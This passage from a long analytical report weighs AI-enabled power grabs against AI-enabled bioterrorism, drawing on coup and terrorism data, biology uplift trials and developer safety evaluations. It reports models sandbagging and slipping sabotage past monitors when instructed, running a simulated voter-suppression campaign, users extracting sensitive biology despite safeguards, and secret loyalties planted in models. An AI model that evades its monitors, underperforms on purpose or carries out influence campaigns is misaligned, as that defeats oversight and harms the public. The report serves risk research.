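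Suppose the board takes his side and they agree to remove the rule. If the AI accepts the new training, the protection is gone. The AI can keep the protection only by resisting, and then it is no longer obedient. Resisting also creates another danger, because the AI might refuse to let its makers change it even when it is wrong. Anthropic chose the obedient option. Claude may refuse to take part in a task, but it is not supposed to resist legitimate efforts to retrain it or shut it down.

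Obedient AI can therefore protect the public from some of its controllers, but not from all of them acting together. How much it protects depends on how many people have to agree before anyone can change its rules. If a chief executive can change them alone, they will delay him for about as long as the retraining takes. If he also needs approval from the board, an outside auditor and a government regulator, he needs accomplices again, and any of them could refuse or tell someone.

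Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they point out that he couldn't remove all of them, such as government oversight, by himself. They also think some leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity, so safeguards that a determined plotter could eventually defeat might still keep other leaders from plotting at all.

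## Are power-seeking rulers more common than mass-casualty terrorists?

The main evidence for the claim that power-seekers are more common than mass killers comes from political scientists' counts of leaders who tried to seize power and other researchers' counts of terrorist attacks and their victims. Nobody can count the leaders who would seize power if they saw a clear opportunity.

Power-seeking rulers appear to have been more common than mass-casualty terrorists. Soldiers and officials have overthrown more than 200 governments since 1950, while no terrorist has killed 10,000 people in one attack. But hardly any of those governments were in rich, long-established democracies, and terrorists may have failed to kill more people because they lacked skills that AI could supply.

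### Counting coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open effort by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet plot, which pushed Mikhail Gorbachev aside for three days, counts as a failure. The paper counts 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded. Davidson similarly told 80,000 Hours that there were more than 200 successful military coups in the second half of the twentieth century.

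The count is strict. Powell and Thyne excluded about 800 of the 1,259 alleged coups that earlier researchers had listed. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 cases. Another 167 were plots or rumours, which they left out partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. They also excluded rebellions, popular uprisings and foreign invasions.

Powell and Thyne's data exclude two kinds of power grab that matter a great deal here. They removed 52 executive coups, in which a leader already in office seized extra powers. They also required the plotters to belong to the state, so a chief executive who took over a country with his company's AI would not count.

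Coups have become less common. Twelve succeeded in 1963 and twelve in 1966. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, using a later version of the same data, gives 245 successes by the end of 2024, which implies only about 18 in the fourteen years after 2010. Most of the recent ones were in Africa, where *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov 2026) counts eleven between 2020 and 2025. Soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau late in 2025, but Benin's government defeated an attempt within a day, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* An attempt in Niger in August 2026 also failed (Cascais and Barry 2026, *Niger's failed coup exposes cracks in the military*). The totals may change, because Powell and Thyne announced that month that substantial revisions were coming.

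### How far does the rate fall in rich democracies?

A country-year is one country observed for one year. If the world had about 150 independent states on average between 1950 and 2010, those 61 years contain 9,150 country-years. Dividing 227 successful coups by 9,150 gives 2.5%, or one successful coup every 40 years in an average country. The table repeats this calculation for other groups, assuming about 195 states after 2010 and 35 in Europe before then.

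| Countries and period | Country-years | Successful coups | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All states, 1950–2010 | 9,150 | 227 | 2.5% |
| All states, 2011–2024 | 2,730 | about 18 | 0.7% |
| Europe, 1950–2010 | 2,135 | 4 | 0.2% |
| Twenty long-standing democracies, 1950–2010 | 1,220 | 0 | probably below 0.25% |

The last row covers the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and fifteen countries in western and northern Europe that have been democracies since about 1950. At the worldwide rate, they would have had about 30 successful coups. They had none, unless France in 1958 counts. An army revolt in Algeria brought Charles de Gaulle back to power that year, but parliament voted him in.

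These countries had no coups during the period, but their risk could still be above zero. If the true rate were 0.25% a year, they would have had about a 5% chance of avoiding a coup throughout. So their rate is probably at least ten times lower than the worldwide one, and it could be far lower.

The list also benefits from hindsight, because it contains only countries whose democracies survived. Chile had been electing its presidents for four decades when the army overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973, and nobody making such a list today would include it. Chile was much poorer than the twenty, though, and wealth seems to matter. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?*, some scholars explain coups almost entirely by a country's level of economic development. A previous successful coup also makes another attempt much more likely, and most of the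 twenty have no such history.

*Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an LSE student project, reports that more than 90% of coups happened under undemocratic governments, and that countries mixing democracy and autocracy are especially vulnerable. Meyersson (2016), in *Political Man on Horseback*, finds that the rare coups against elected leaders tend to bring in authoritarian institutions, whereas coups in existing autocracies sometimes even seem to help economic growth. Most of the 227 coups therefore replaced one undemocratic government with another, which is very different from what people fear in the United States.

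### Elected leaders who remove the checks

Executive coups are gradual, so they need a different measure. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg asks thousands of country experts to score features of democracy such as the fairness of elections. It counts a country as "autocratizing" when small yearly falls in its democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, add up to more than 0.1.

By this measure, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The 44 countries are home to 3.4 billion people, or 41% of the world's population. Only 18 countries were becoming more democratic. The number of declining countries has dropped slightly from a peak of 50 in 2021, but some, such as Russia and Türkiye, left the list because their leaders had succeeded in establishing stable autocracies.

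Over the past 25 years there were 105 of these declines in 75 countries, or about four a year, which is roughly three times the recent rate of successful coups. Unlike coups, they also happen in rich democracies. Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the ten countries that V-Dem added for 2025, so at least three of the twenty long-standing democracies were in decline at once.

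The American fall is the steepest of the three. Nord and colleagues found that only six countries had lost more in a single year since 2000. Five of those had just had a military coup, and in the sixth, Tunisia, the president had carried out a coup himself. Most of the American decline came from weaker checks on the president, especially those from Congress, whose score fell by a third. The scores for elections hardly changed.

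However, a decline is much less serious than an executive coup. V-Dem still classes all twenty countries as democracies, and a score can fall by 0.1 without any leader intending to stay in power permanently. The scores also depend on experts' judgement. Our World in Data (2022) compared several ways of measuring democracy and found that they all show a substantial worldwide decline, but called its extent uncertain and limited. According to Re: Russia, Staffan Lindberg, who edits the V-Dem report, observes that today's declines are much slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

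Davidson's best example of democratic collapse is Venezuela. He told 80,000 Hours that it had been a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years when voters elected Hugo Chávez, and that nearly all the checks on the government disappeared over the next 10 to 20 years. Venezuela was never as rich or as stable as the United States, but it shows that a democracy can collapse even after 40 years of elections.

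V-Dem classifies China, the other leading AI power, as a closed autocracy, meaning that it does not hold multiparty elections for the national leadership. The Communist Party already rules without effective checks, so a low rate of coups there should not reassure anyone worried about power concentration. AI could change how long the party's rule lasts and how tight it becomes.

### Counting terrorist attacks

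The Global Terrorism Database, maintained by researchers at the University of Maryland, lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. It leaves out violence by governments, lawful warfare and crimes without a political motive, including most American school shootings, as Our World in Data's *Terrorism deaths* explains. The early figures are less reliable. START says on the project's home page that the definition changed slightly for attacks after 1997 and that some old news sources had disappeared before anyone could search them.

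Most terrorist attacks kill few people or none. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) examined 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019. About half killed nobody, and only 149 killed more than 100 people. In most of those 149, the attackers used bombs or guns, or took hostages.

That is still about three such attacks a year, close to the average of 3.7 successful coups a year between 1950 and 2010. The claim that power-seekers are more common therefore needs a threshold for mass killing higher than 100 deaths. The deadliest terrorist attack on record, on September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people, so no terrorist attack would count at a threshold of 10,000.

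The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) uses a separate database that starts in 2007. It recorded 5,582 deaths from terrorism in 2025, about half the 10,882 recorded in 2015, the worst year. The deadliest attack of 2025 killed 120 people, while the deadliest of 2023 killed more than 1,100. Only 1% of the deaths happened outside countries with an armed conflict.

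A small average can mislead, because a few attacks cause a large share of the deaths. The deadliest 1% of attacks in the Global Terrorism Database accounted for 32% of all deaths, according to *Terrorist Attacks Escalate in Frequency and Fatalities Preceding Highly Lethal Attacks*. The worst attack of the next fifty years could therefore be much worse than any in the last fifty, even if terrorists do not become more numerous or skilled.

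Islamic State, al-Shabaab, the Pakistani Taliban and JNIM (an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa) caused 70% of terrorism deaths in 2025, and all four want to govern territory. The Institute for Economics & Peace thinks jihadists in sub-Saharan Africa have begun to attack civilians less because they want the support of people in the areas they have captured. A group that hopes to rule a population has a reason not to wipe it out, and a pandemic would also kill its own supporters.

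So most terrorist killing is done by people who want power but lack an army big enough to take it. This supports the claim about motives. It also means that people who want to kill everyone are a small minority even among terrorists, and that counting ordinary attacks is a poor way to estimate their number.

### Who has tried to kill with germs or gas?

The most important case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with thousands of followers, trained scientists and plenty of money. In March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured about 5,500 others, the most injuries of any attack in *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020*.

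Aum had tried biological weapons first. Its scientists worked on botulinum toxin without success, and in 1993 they sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Nobody seems to have caught the disease, because the cult had grown a harmless strain that vets use as a vaccine. Aum's failure is the best evidence that some terrorists have wanted to kill on a huge scale and failed only because they did not know how. An AI that could explain which strain to use might have helped Aum greatly, though the cult would still have had to grow and spread it effectively.

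There are few other cases. Al-Qaeda was trying to develop anthrax in Afghanistan before the American invasion of 2001. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh put salmonella in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, making 751 people ill but killing nobody. They hoped to keep voters at home so that their own candidates would win a county election.

Aum also had political ambitions. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, ran for parliament in 1990 with two dozen followers, all of whom lost, and the cult later planned to overthrow the government. Asahara also preached that the end of the world was near, so it is hard to say whether mass killing or power was his main aim, and a count of mass-casualty terrorists and power-seekers would have to include him in both groups.

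Governments have been much better at making biological weapons than terrorists have. Japan's army spread plague and cholera in China in the early 1940s and killed far more people with germs than any terrorist group has. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, even after signing the treaty that banned them. In 1979, anthrax leaked from one of its military plants and killed more than 60 people.

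Programmes like these do not fit clearly under either risk. The people who run them are not terrorists, so they fall outside misuse as this report uses the word, and most of them want to win or deter a war, not rule their own country without checks. Leaving these programmes out makes both risks look smaller. Their staff can also become terrorists. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001.

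### Governments have killed far more people than terrorists have

Comparing deaths supports the claim more strongly than comparing events. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for less than four years, from 1975 to 1979, and caused between 1.5 and 2 million deaths, about a quarter of the population, through execution, starvation, overwork and disease. That is seven to nine times the 219,078 deaths from terrorism that the Global Terrorism Database recorded worldwide over roughly its first four decades.

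Idi Amin took power in Uganda in 1971 through an ordinary coup. His government killed an estimated 100,000 to 500,000 people. If the true number is near the middle of that range, his coup led to more deaths than four decades of terrorism.

But Amin and the Khmer Rouge are extreme cases. Most coups are bloodless, and most of the governments that followed them killed far fewer people. The Khmer Rouge are not in the coup data because they took power by winning a civil war. Powell and Thyne also leave out the 1994 assassination of Rwanda's president, which came just before a genocide that killed at least half a million people, because the assassins were not part of his government. So one cannot simply multiply the number of coups by the death toll of the worst regimes.

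It is also unclear how far this history applies to obedient AI. The Khmer Rouge relied on human soldiers and guards to kill, and found plenty who were willing. If AI removes the need for such people, future regimes might find mass killing easier. But they might also have less reason to do it if their rulers can watch everyone and have nothing to fear from them.

### Which past is the right guide?

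A defender of the claim can point to a worldwide coup rate of 2.5% a year and to 44 governments now weakening their democracies. A critic can reply that the countries that lead in AI are the ones that matter, and that no rich, long-standing democracy has clearly lost its government to a coup since 1950. Both are describing the same data, but they disagree about which countries the United States will resemble in the 2030s.

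The answer depends on why rich democracies have been safe. If their soldiers' loyalty is the main reason, obedient machines could remove that protection, and the worldwide rate would become a better guide than the American one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this safety may not last once armies use AI. If the protection comes mainly from prosperity, free courts or voters who would not tolerate a dictator, automating the army would remove less of it.

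The two sides disagree less about executive coups. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have recently looked much less robust against these than against military coups. V-Dem's data show the process beginning in several of the richest democracies, though it has not yet finished in any of them, so the critic cannot rely on a clean record.

A similar doubt applies to terrorists. Biological attacks may have been rare because hardly anyone wants to carry them out, in which case AI will not increase their number much, or because would-be killers lacked the skills, in which case the past rate is nearly worthless as a forecast. Aum's failure with anthrax suggests that lack of skill is part of the explanation. But most terrorists could already kill more people with bombs and guns than they do, which suggests that lack of motive is also part of it.

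Suppose that since 1970, three groups or individuals seriously wanted to kill thousands of people with germs but failed for lack of skill. That is about one every 19 years. If AI had let half of them succeed, there would have been one such attack about every 37 years, a rate of 2.7% a year. For a coup in the United States to become equally likely, AI would have to raise the risk about tenfold, from at most 0.25% a year to roughly the worldwide average for 1950 to 2010.

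The three and the half are both guesses, but the example shows that AI could make mass killing by terrorists more frequent than coups in the leading democracies, even though coups have been far more frequent in the past. We would need experiments rather than historical records to find out whether AI helps attackers that much.

### A few people in the right place, or one person among billions

More people want power than want to cause mass casualties, but the risk depends on how many people with each motive are in a position to act. Suppose 200 people in the United States, such as the president, senior officials, generals and the heads of AI companies, could make a serious attempt to seize the country, and one in a hundred of them would try if he expected to succeed. That would be two people. If one person in a billion wants to cause a catastrophe with germs, there are about eight such people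 in the world. In this example, there are more potential terrorists than potential usurpers, even though their motive is rarer, because they could come from the whole world's population rather than a group of 200.

Almost none of the eight could act on their wishes now. They would need money, a laboratory and probably helpers, as Aum did. An AI that reduced these needs would enable more of them to attack, and an open-weight model would be available to all of them at once. The two power-seekers are already close to what they need. This suggests that AI could increase the number of capable terrorists by a larger factor than that of capable plotters, because the terrorists start from almost nothing.

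Lone attackers carried out 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the past five years, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. They were also three times as likely to succeed as groups of two or more, perhaps because they had no accomplices who could betray them. An AI that replaced accomplices would let one person attempt what used to take a team, without the risk that a teammate would talk. It would help a plotter inside a government or a company in the same way.

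Between 2022 and 2025, police foiled 68% of the terrorist plots that involved only adults and 97% of those that involved a minor. If they also stopped 68% of biological attacks, only two or three of the eight would succeed, but a 32% chance of success would still be alarming if each attack could kill a million people. A general or chief executive who plots a coup also has to fear the police. A president who is slowly removing the checks on his power has much less to fear from them, because he can often choose who runs the investigation.

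## What has been measured, and what is still speculation?

Researchers have begun to test how much AI would help a terrorist by giving untrained people access to AI in a laboratory and counting how many finish the work. AI companies have also published thresholds for dangerous biological help, and they test new models against them. Nobody can run an experiment on a coup, and Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AI would need capabilities "far beyond those we see today" to raise the risk of one notably. A sceptic can therefore object that ranking power concentration first places a risk that has only been forecast above one that researchers have begun to measure.

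How far this objection helps the sceptic depends on what the measurements found.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biosecurity researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better someone performs a dangerous task with AI than with ordinary resources such as a search engine. The research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, and paid them to work alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

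A randomized trial gave 76 people internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone could attempt five tasks that together imitate the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials themselves. The judges did not know who had used AI.

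Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks.

The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though each difference was small enough to be chance. In keeping human cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

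In the chat logs, the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when they had to analyse DNA sequences. This may be why AI did not help more, since a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

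So few people finished that the trial was a weak test. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. The result is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not give novices a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but poor evidence about smaller gains or newer models.

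### Problems on a screen

AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had tried four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models, despite the safeguards.

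One of the sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped to create. Its questions describe practical problems in virology experiments that people usually learn to solve through years of lab work. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that the result shocked his team at first. He came to think that people call this knowledge "tacit" because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, while a model can hold them without that experience.

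Newer models have done better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's safety tests, reports that the model scored 58% on this test, while experts average 22%. But the test covers only part of what an attacker would need. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

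The laboratory trial and the screen tests differ partly because experts write the test questions in precise technical language, while a novice at a bench may not know what to ask. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Laboratory robots could also reduce the need for manual skill. For *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had an AI model write the instructions for a robot, which then joined pieces of DNA.

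### What the developers find

A table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) shows that most early uplift trials were small and found no significant effect. A 2025 laboratory trial by Anthropic had only eight participants. Later models have made developers more cautious.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold, though it acknowledged that it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model had not reached the higher one.

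The evidence behind these judgements is mixed. On two long virology exercises, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with a version that had few safeguards gave its help a median rating of 2 out of 4. A 2 means the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means its help was comparable to a world-leading specialist's. One chemist gave it 0, and no expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

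Anthropic also found that the model made overconfident plans and presented guesses as real quantities. People who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors, but others carried them forward. This agrees with the laboratory trial and suggests that AI may so far help trained attackers more than untrained ones. Anthropic wrote that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

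### From uplift to expected deaths

Measuring uplift is not enough to estimate how many people might die. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to link uplift to deaths for one scenario, in which individuals or very small groups engineer a virus to start an epidemic. He estimates how many people have various kinds of training, what share of them could make a virus, how many would be stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people it would kill.

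He then supposes that AI becomes both a laboratory coach, which enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and an operations coach, which helps them plan an attack. The table shows how this changes the number of attempts by such graduates, before subtracting those that the police or other defences would stop.

| Step | Without the AI coach | With the AI coach |
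|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 20 million |
| Share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 1% | 11% |
| Graduates with the skill | 200,000 | 2.2 million |
| Share of them who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.006 | 0.132 |

Attempts would go from one every 167 years to one every seven or eight years. Righetti thinks that about a fifth of the attacks that get past the defences would grow into an epidemic, with perhaps 2.5 million deaths. When he also includes people with biology doctorates and people without science degrees, he estimates the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 a year to 14,000. If AI also helped to discover dangerous new viruses, expected deaths could reach 50,000 a year. All these figures assume that nobody adds further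 safeguards.

He ran simulations over a wide range of values for each step, so multiplying the central values only roughly matches his results. With the AI coach, his estimates of expected deaths range from 1,200 to 305,000 a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median estimate of the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their estimate of expected deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

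Righetti is also a senior author of the Active Site trial, which tested the step that matters most in his model. The trial's central result was no gain from AI, but its margin of error extends to AI making success 2.62 times as likely. That would raise a 6.6% success rate to about 17%, a gain of almost 11 percentage points, so the trial cannot quite rule out the 10-point gain he assumes.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on a broader question, the yearly chance of any human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's test. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3 had reached it by April 2025. The experts thought the risk would fall back to 0.4% with screening of DNA orders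 and stronger safeguards on AI models.

Estimates of the risk from power-seekers are much less developed. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, but they guessed that range directly. Righetti calculated his estimate from several numbers, so a reader who disagrees with one of them can replace it and see how the result changes.

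### Persuasion, hacking and hidden aims

Some of the AI abilities involved in coup scenarios can now be measured. Davidson and colleagues list the abilities relevant to a coup as weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and hacking.

The clearest result is for hacking. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI had defined that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra can do the first with the right tools and access. Hacking is therefore no longer a speculative part of the scenario, although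 this result is well short of showing that Astra could capture an army's weapons.

Persuasion experiments on people have also found real effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 people in Britain talk to AI models about political issues. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more so. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But shifting someone's opinion on a policy is a different task from convincing a colonel that the army has already changed sides, which is what a coup plotter needs to do.

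Anthropic has tested whether a model can run a whole influence campaign. It put a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training on simulated social media platforms and told it to discourage one candidate's supporters from voting. The model had to create accounts, post for several weeks and recover when the platforms banned it. Its median score was 29.5 out of 32, compared with 24 for Mythos 5. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the score was close to the maximum and Claude simulated the voters. No one knows whether real people would come to trust the accounts or change their minds for long.

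Real campaigns give a more modest picture. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations. People ran both operations and used AI to save work. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. The Iranian operators published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

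Developers have also begun to measure how well a model can hide its actions, which a secretly loyal AI would need to do for years. OpenAI found that, when testers told it to, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing and could sometimes get sabotage past them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at completing hidden side tasks undetected. These tests used short tasks under artificial conditions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that there is low risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which would include secret loyalties.

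### Would a model help someone seize power?

Anthropic's tests of whether its models will help with harmful requests are closely related to this question. Mythos 5.1 responded safely to almost all of the 300 harmful requests about elections that testers sent it. It did worse in longer conversations, where it responded appropriately about 90% of the time. In a broader audit, one AI model ran about 4,100 sessions with Mythos 5.1 and another scored its behaviour. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe people who claimed, without proof, to have authorisation.

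That second weakness would matter in a coup, because a plotter would claim to be the lawful authority. But the audit's misuse score combines many kinds of request, so it doesn't show how Claude would treat a president who planned to ignore a court.

Even a perfect score would mainly reassure people about what Claude's customers could do with it, because a company also has versions with fewer safeguards. The safety-trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused to run the voter-suppression campaign, but a version of the same underlying model with less safety training scored 29.5.

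The table compares the abilities that a plotter might want with the nearest available evidence.

| Ability | Nearest evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold | Whether it could seize control of a defended army's weapons |
| Persuasion | Experiments on the public and simulated campaigns | Whether it would work on officers and officials in a crisis |
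| Hiding an aim | Models evade monitors when told to | Whether a planted loyalty would survive years of audits and retraining |
| Strategic planning | Anthropic finds poor strategic judgement in weapons research | Whether AI advice would improve a political plot |
| Weapons development | Developers' biological and chemical tests | Whether a small group could design and build an armed force in secret |
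| Military and government work | Ukraine's supply robots and AI in government offices | What such systems would do when a leader and a court disagree |

Anthropic's one threshold that bears on national power covers AI that could speed up research in fields such as weapons development enough to upset the global balance of power. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below it. The threshold concerns the speed of research, so testing against it would not show whether a president could use a system much slower at research to bypass Congress.

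### Does better evidence mean a bigger danger?

There is more experimental evidence on misuse than on power concentration largely because researchers can recruit students for a laboratory trial but can't recruit a president and an army. This difference in evidence doesn't show which danger is larger. Those who rank power concentration first can add that the best experiment cited by sceptics of that ranking found no significant uplift. If measurements should decide the matter, this result is evidence against the danger from novices as well as a reason to study it.

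The case for misuse also involves much speculation. A trial can estimate how many graduates could make a virus with AI's help, but not how many would want to. Righetti's estimate of that share, 0.06 per million, is a judgement based on a handful of past cases and analogies. If the true figure were ten times lower, the expected deaths from that group would be ten times lower too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues generally that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path, and this applies equally to a virologist's test score and a hacking threshold.

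Another reply is that defenders can't learn from small coups first. They learn about hacking from a huge number of attacks, most of which do limited damage. If a president with an obedient army succeeded once, there might be no court or legislature left to act on what was learned. Davidson and colleagues therefore want safeguards in place before AI can give plotters meaningful help.

This is a good argument for preparing early, but it can't show that the danger is greater, because an engineered pandemic might also come without a small trial run. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Some parts of a coup can also be rehearsed. During an exercise, a government could give an unlawful order to the AI in one of its offices and observe its response. A company could ask one team to plant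 a secret loyalty in a model and another team to find it.

The pace of AI progress supports ranking power concentration above misuse. As forecasters found with the virology test, an ability can go from speculation to measurement years earlier than experts expect, and Astra reached OpenAI's top level for hacking about 17 months after Davidson and colleagues published their report. But AI that matched expert virologists on a test did not make novices succeed in the laboratory. An AI that wrote brilliant plans for a coup might fail similarly when it had to deal with real generals.

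The sceptic's best reply is that an unmeasured scenario can fit any result. If auditors find no secret loyalty in a model, someone who is already convinced can answer that it must be well hidden, and no audit could then change their mind. To avoid this, defenders of the ranking would have to say in advance what would make them lower their estimate. For example, if auditors kept finding the loyalties that other teams had planted, that should count against the chief executive's route to power. If experienced politicians planned no better with AI than without it, that should count against the claim that a plotter would gain much from a million AI advisers.

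### Is the lone virus-maker the right person to study?

Experts also dispute whether measurements of misuse focus on the right people. Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who works at a British think tank, argue that AI companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". They think this leaves states and organised groups under-examined, along with explosives, chemical weapons and diseases that don't spread between people. Righetti acknowledges that his scenario is narrow and that others need separate analysis.

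In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Hersman and Nelson but is more sceptical than they are. He accepts that AI might help with some laboratory work, but thinks an attacker would still struggle to obtain a suitable pathogen and spread it. He asks why an angry loner would go to such trouble when he could buy a rifle, and he challenges those who worry about terrorist groups with such ambitions to name one.

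The biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer take the danger more seriously, but most of them worry more about skilled attackers than about novices. The few known cases of concern fit this view. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had caught several scientists and state-backed research groups using Claude for potentially dangerous biology (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). These cases are weak evidence about who is attempting such work, because a company is more likely to notice some users than others.

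Righetti's estimate depends heavily on whether AI helps people without biology doctorates. Before excluding people who would be stopped, his central values imply about 0.017 attempts a year without the AI coach and about 0.19 with it, an elevenfold increase. Nearly all of the increase comes from people without biology doctorates. If AI helped only those with doctorates, the figure would rise to about 0.026, roughly one and a half times the rate without the coach.

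AI could multiply the number of capable terrorists by more than the number of people capable of plotting to seize power, mainly because so many people now lack the skill to carry out an attack. This reason for ranking misuse above power concentration becomes much weaker if AI continues to help trained people far more than novices. It would become stronger again if the next laboratory trial found that novices using the models of 2026 succeed much more often.

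## Would rule by one AI-equipped group be worse than a mass-casualty attack?

Even if AI makes far more people capable of mass-casualty attacks than of seizing power, a seizure of power could still be the greater danger if it would do much more harm than an attack. Which would do more harm depends partly on what counts as harm.

### Deaths, freedom and the long run

The simplest measure is the number of people who die. Another is how much freedom and justice people lose. 80,000 Hours points out that on some philosophical views, justice and political power are valuable in themselves, so a dictatorship harms its subjects even if it keeps them healthy and rich. A third measure is long-run value, which is how good the whole future will be compared with how good it could have been. It matters most to people who think that future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, count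 as much as we do.

How the catastrophes rank depends on the measure used. The table compares four hypothetical ones, starting with an epidemic about as deadly as the one in Righetti's GovAI report.

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Freedom and justice | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An epidemic kills 2.5 million people | 2.5 million | Little lasting loss | Little or no loss |
| A bloodless coup gives the United States a dictator for 30 years | Few | 340 million people lose their say for 30 years | Little loss if democracy returns |
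| A small group rules the world kindly and permanently | Few | Almost everyone loses their say for good | Disputed |
| A pandemic kills everyone | 8 billion | Nobody is left to be free | Total loss |

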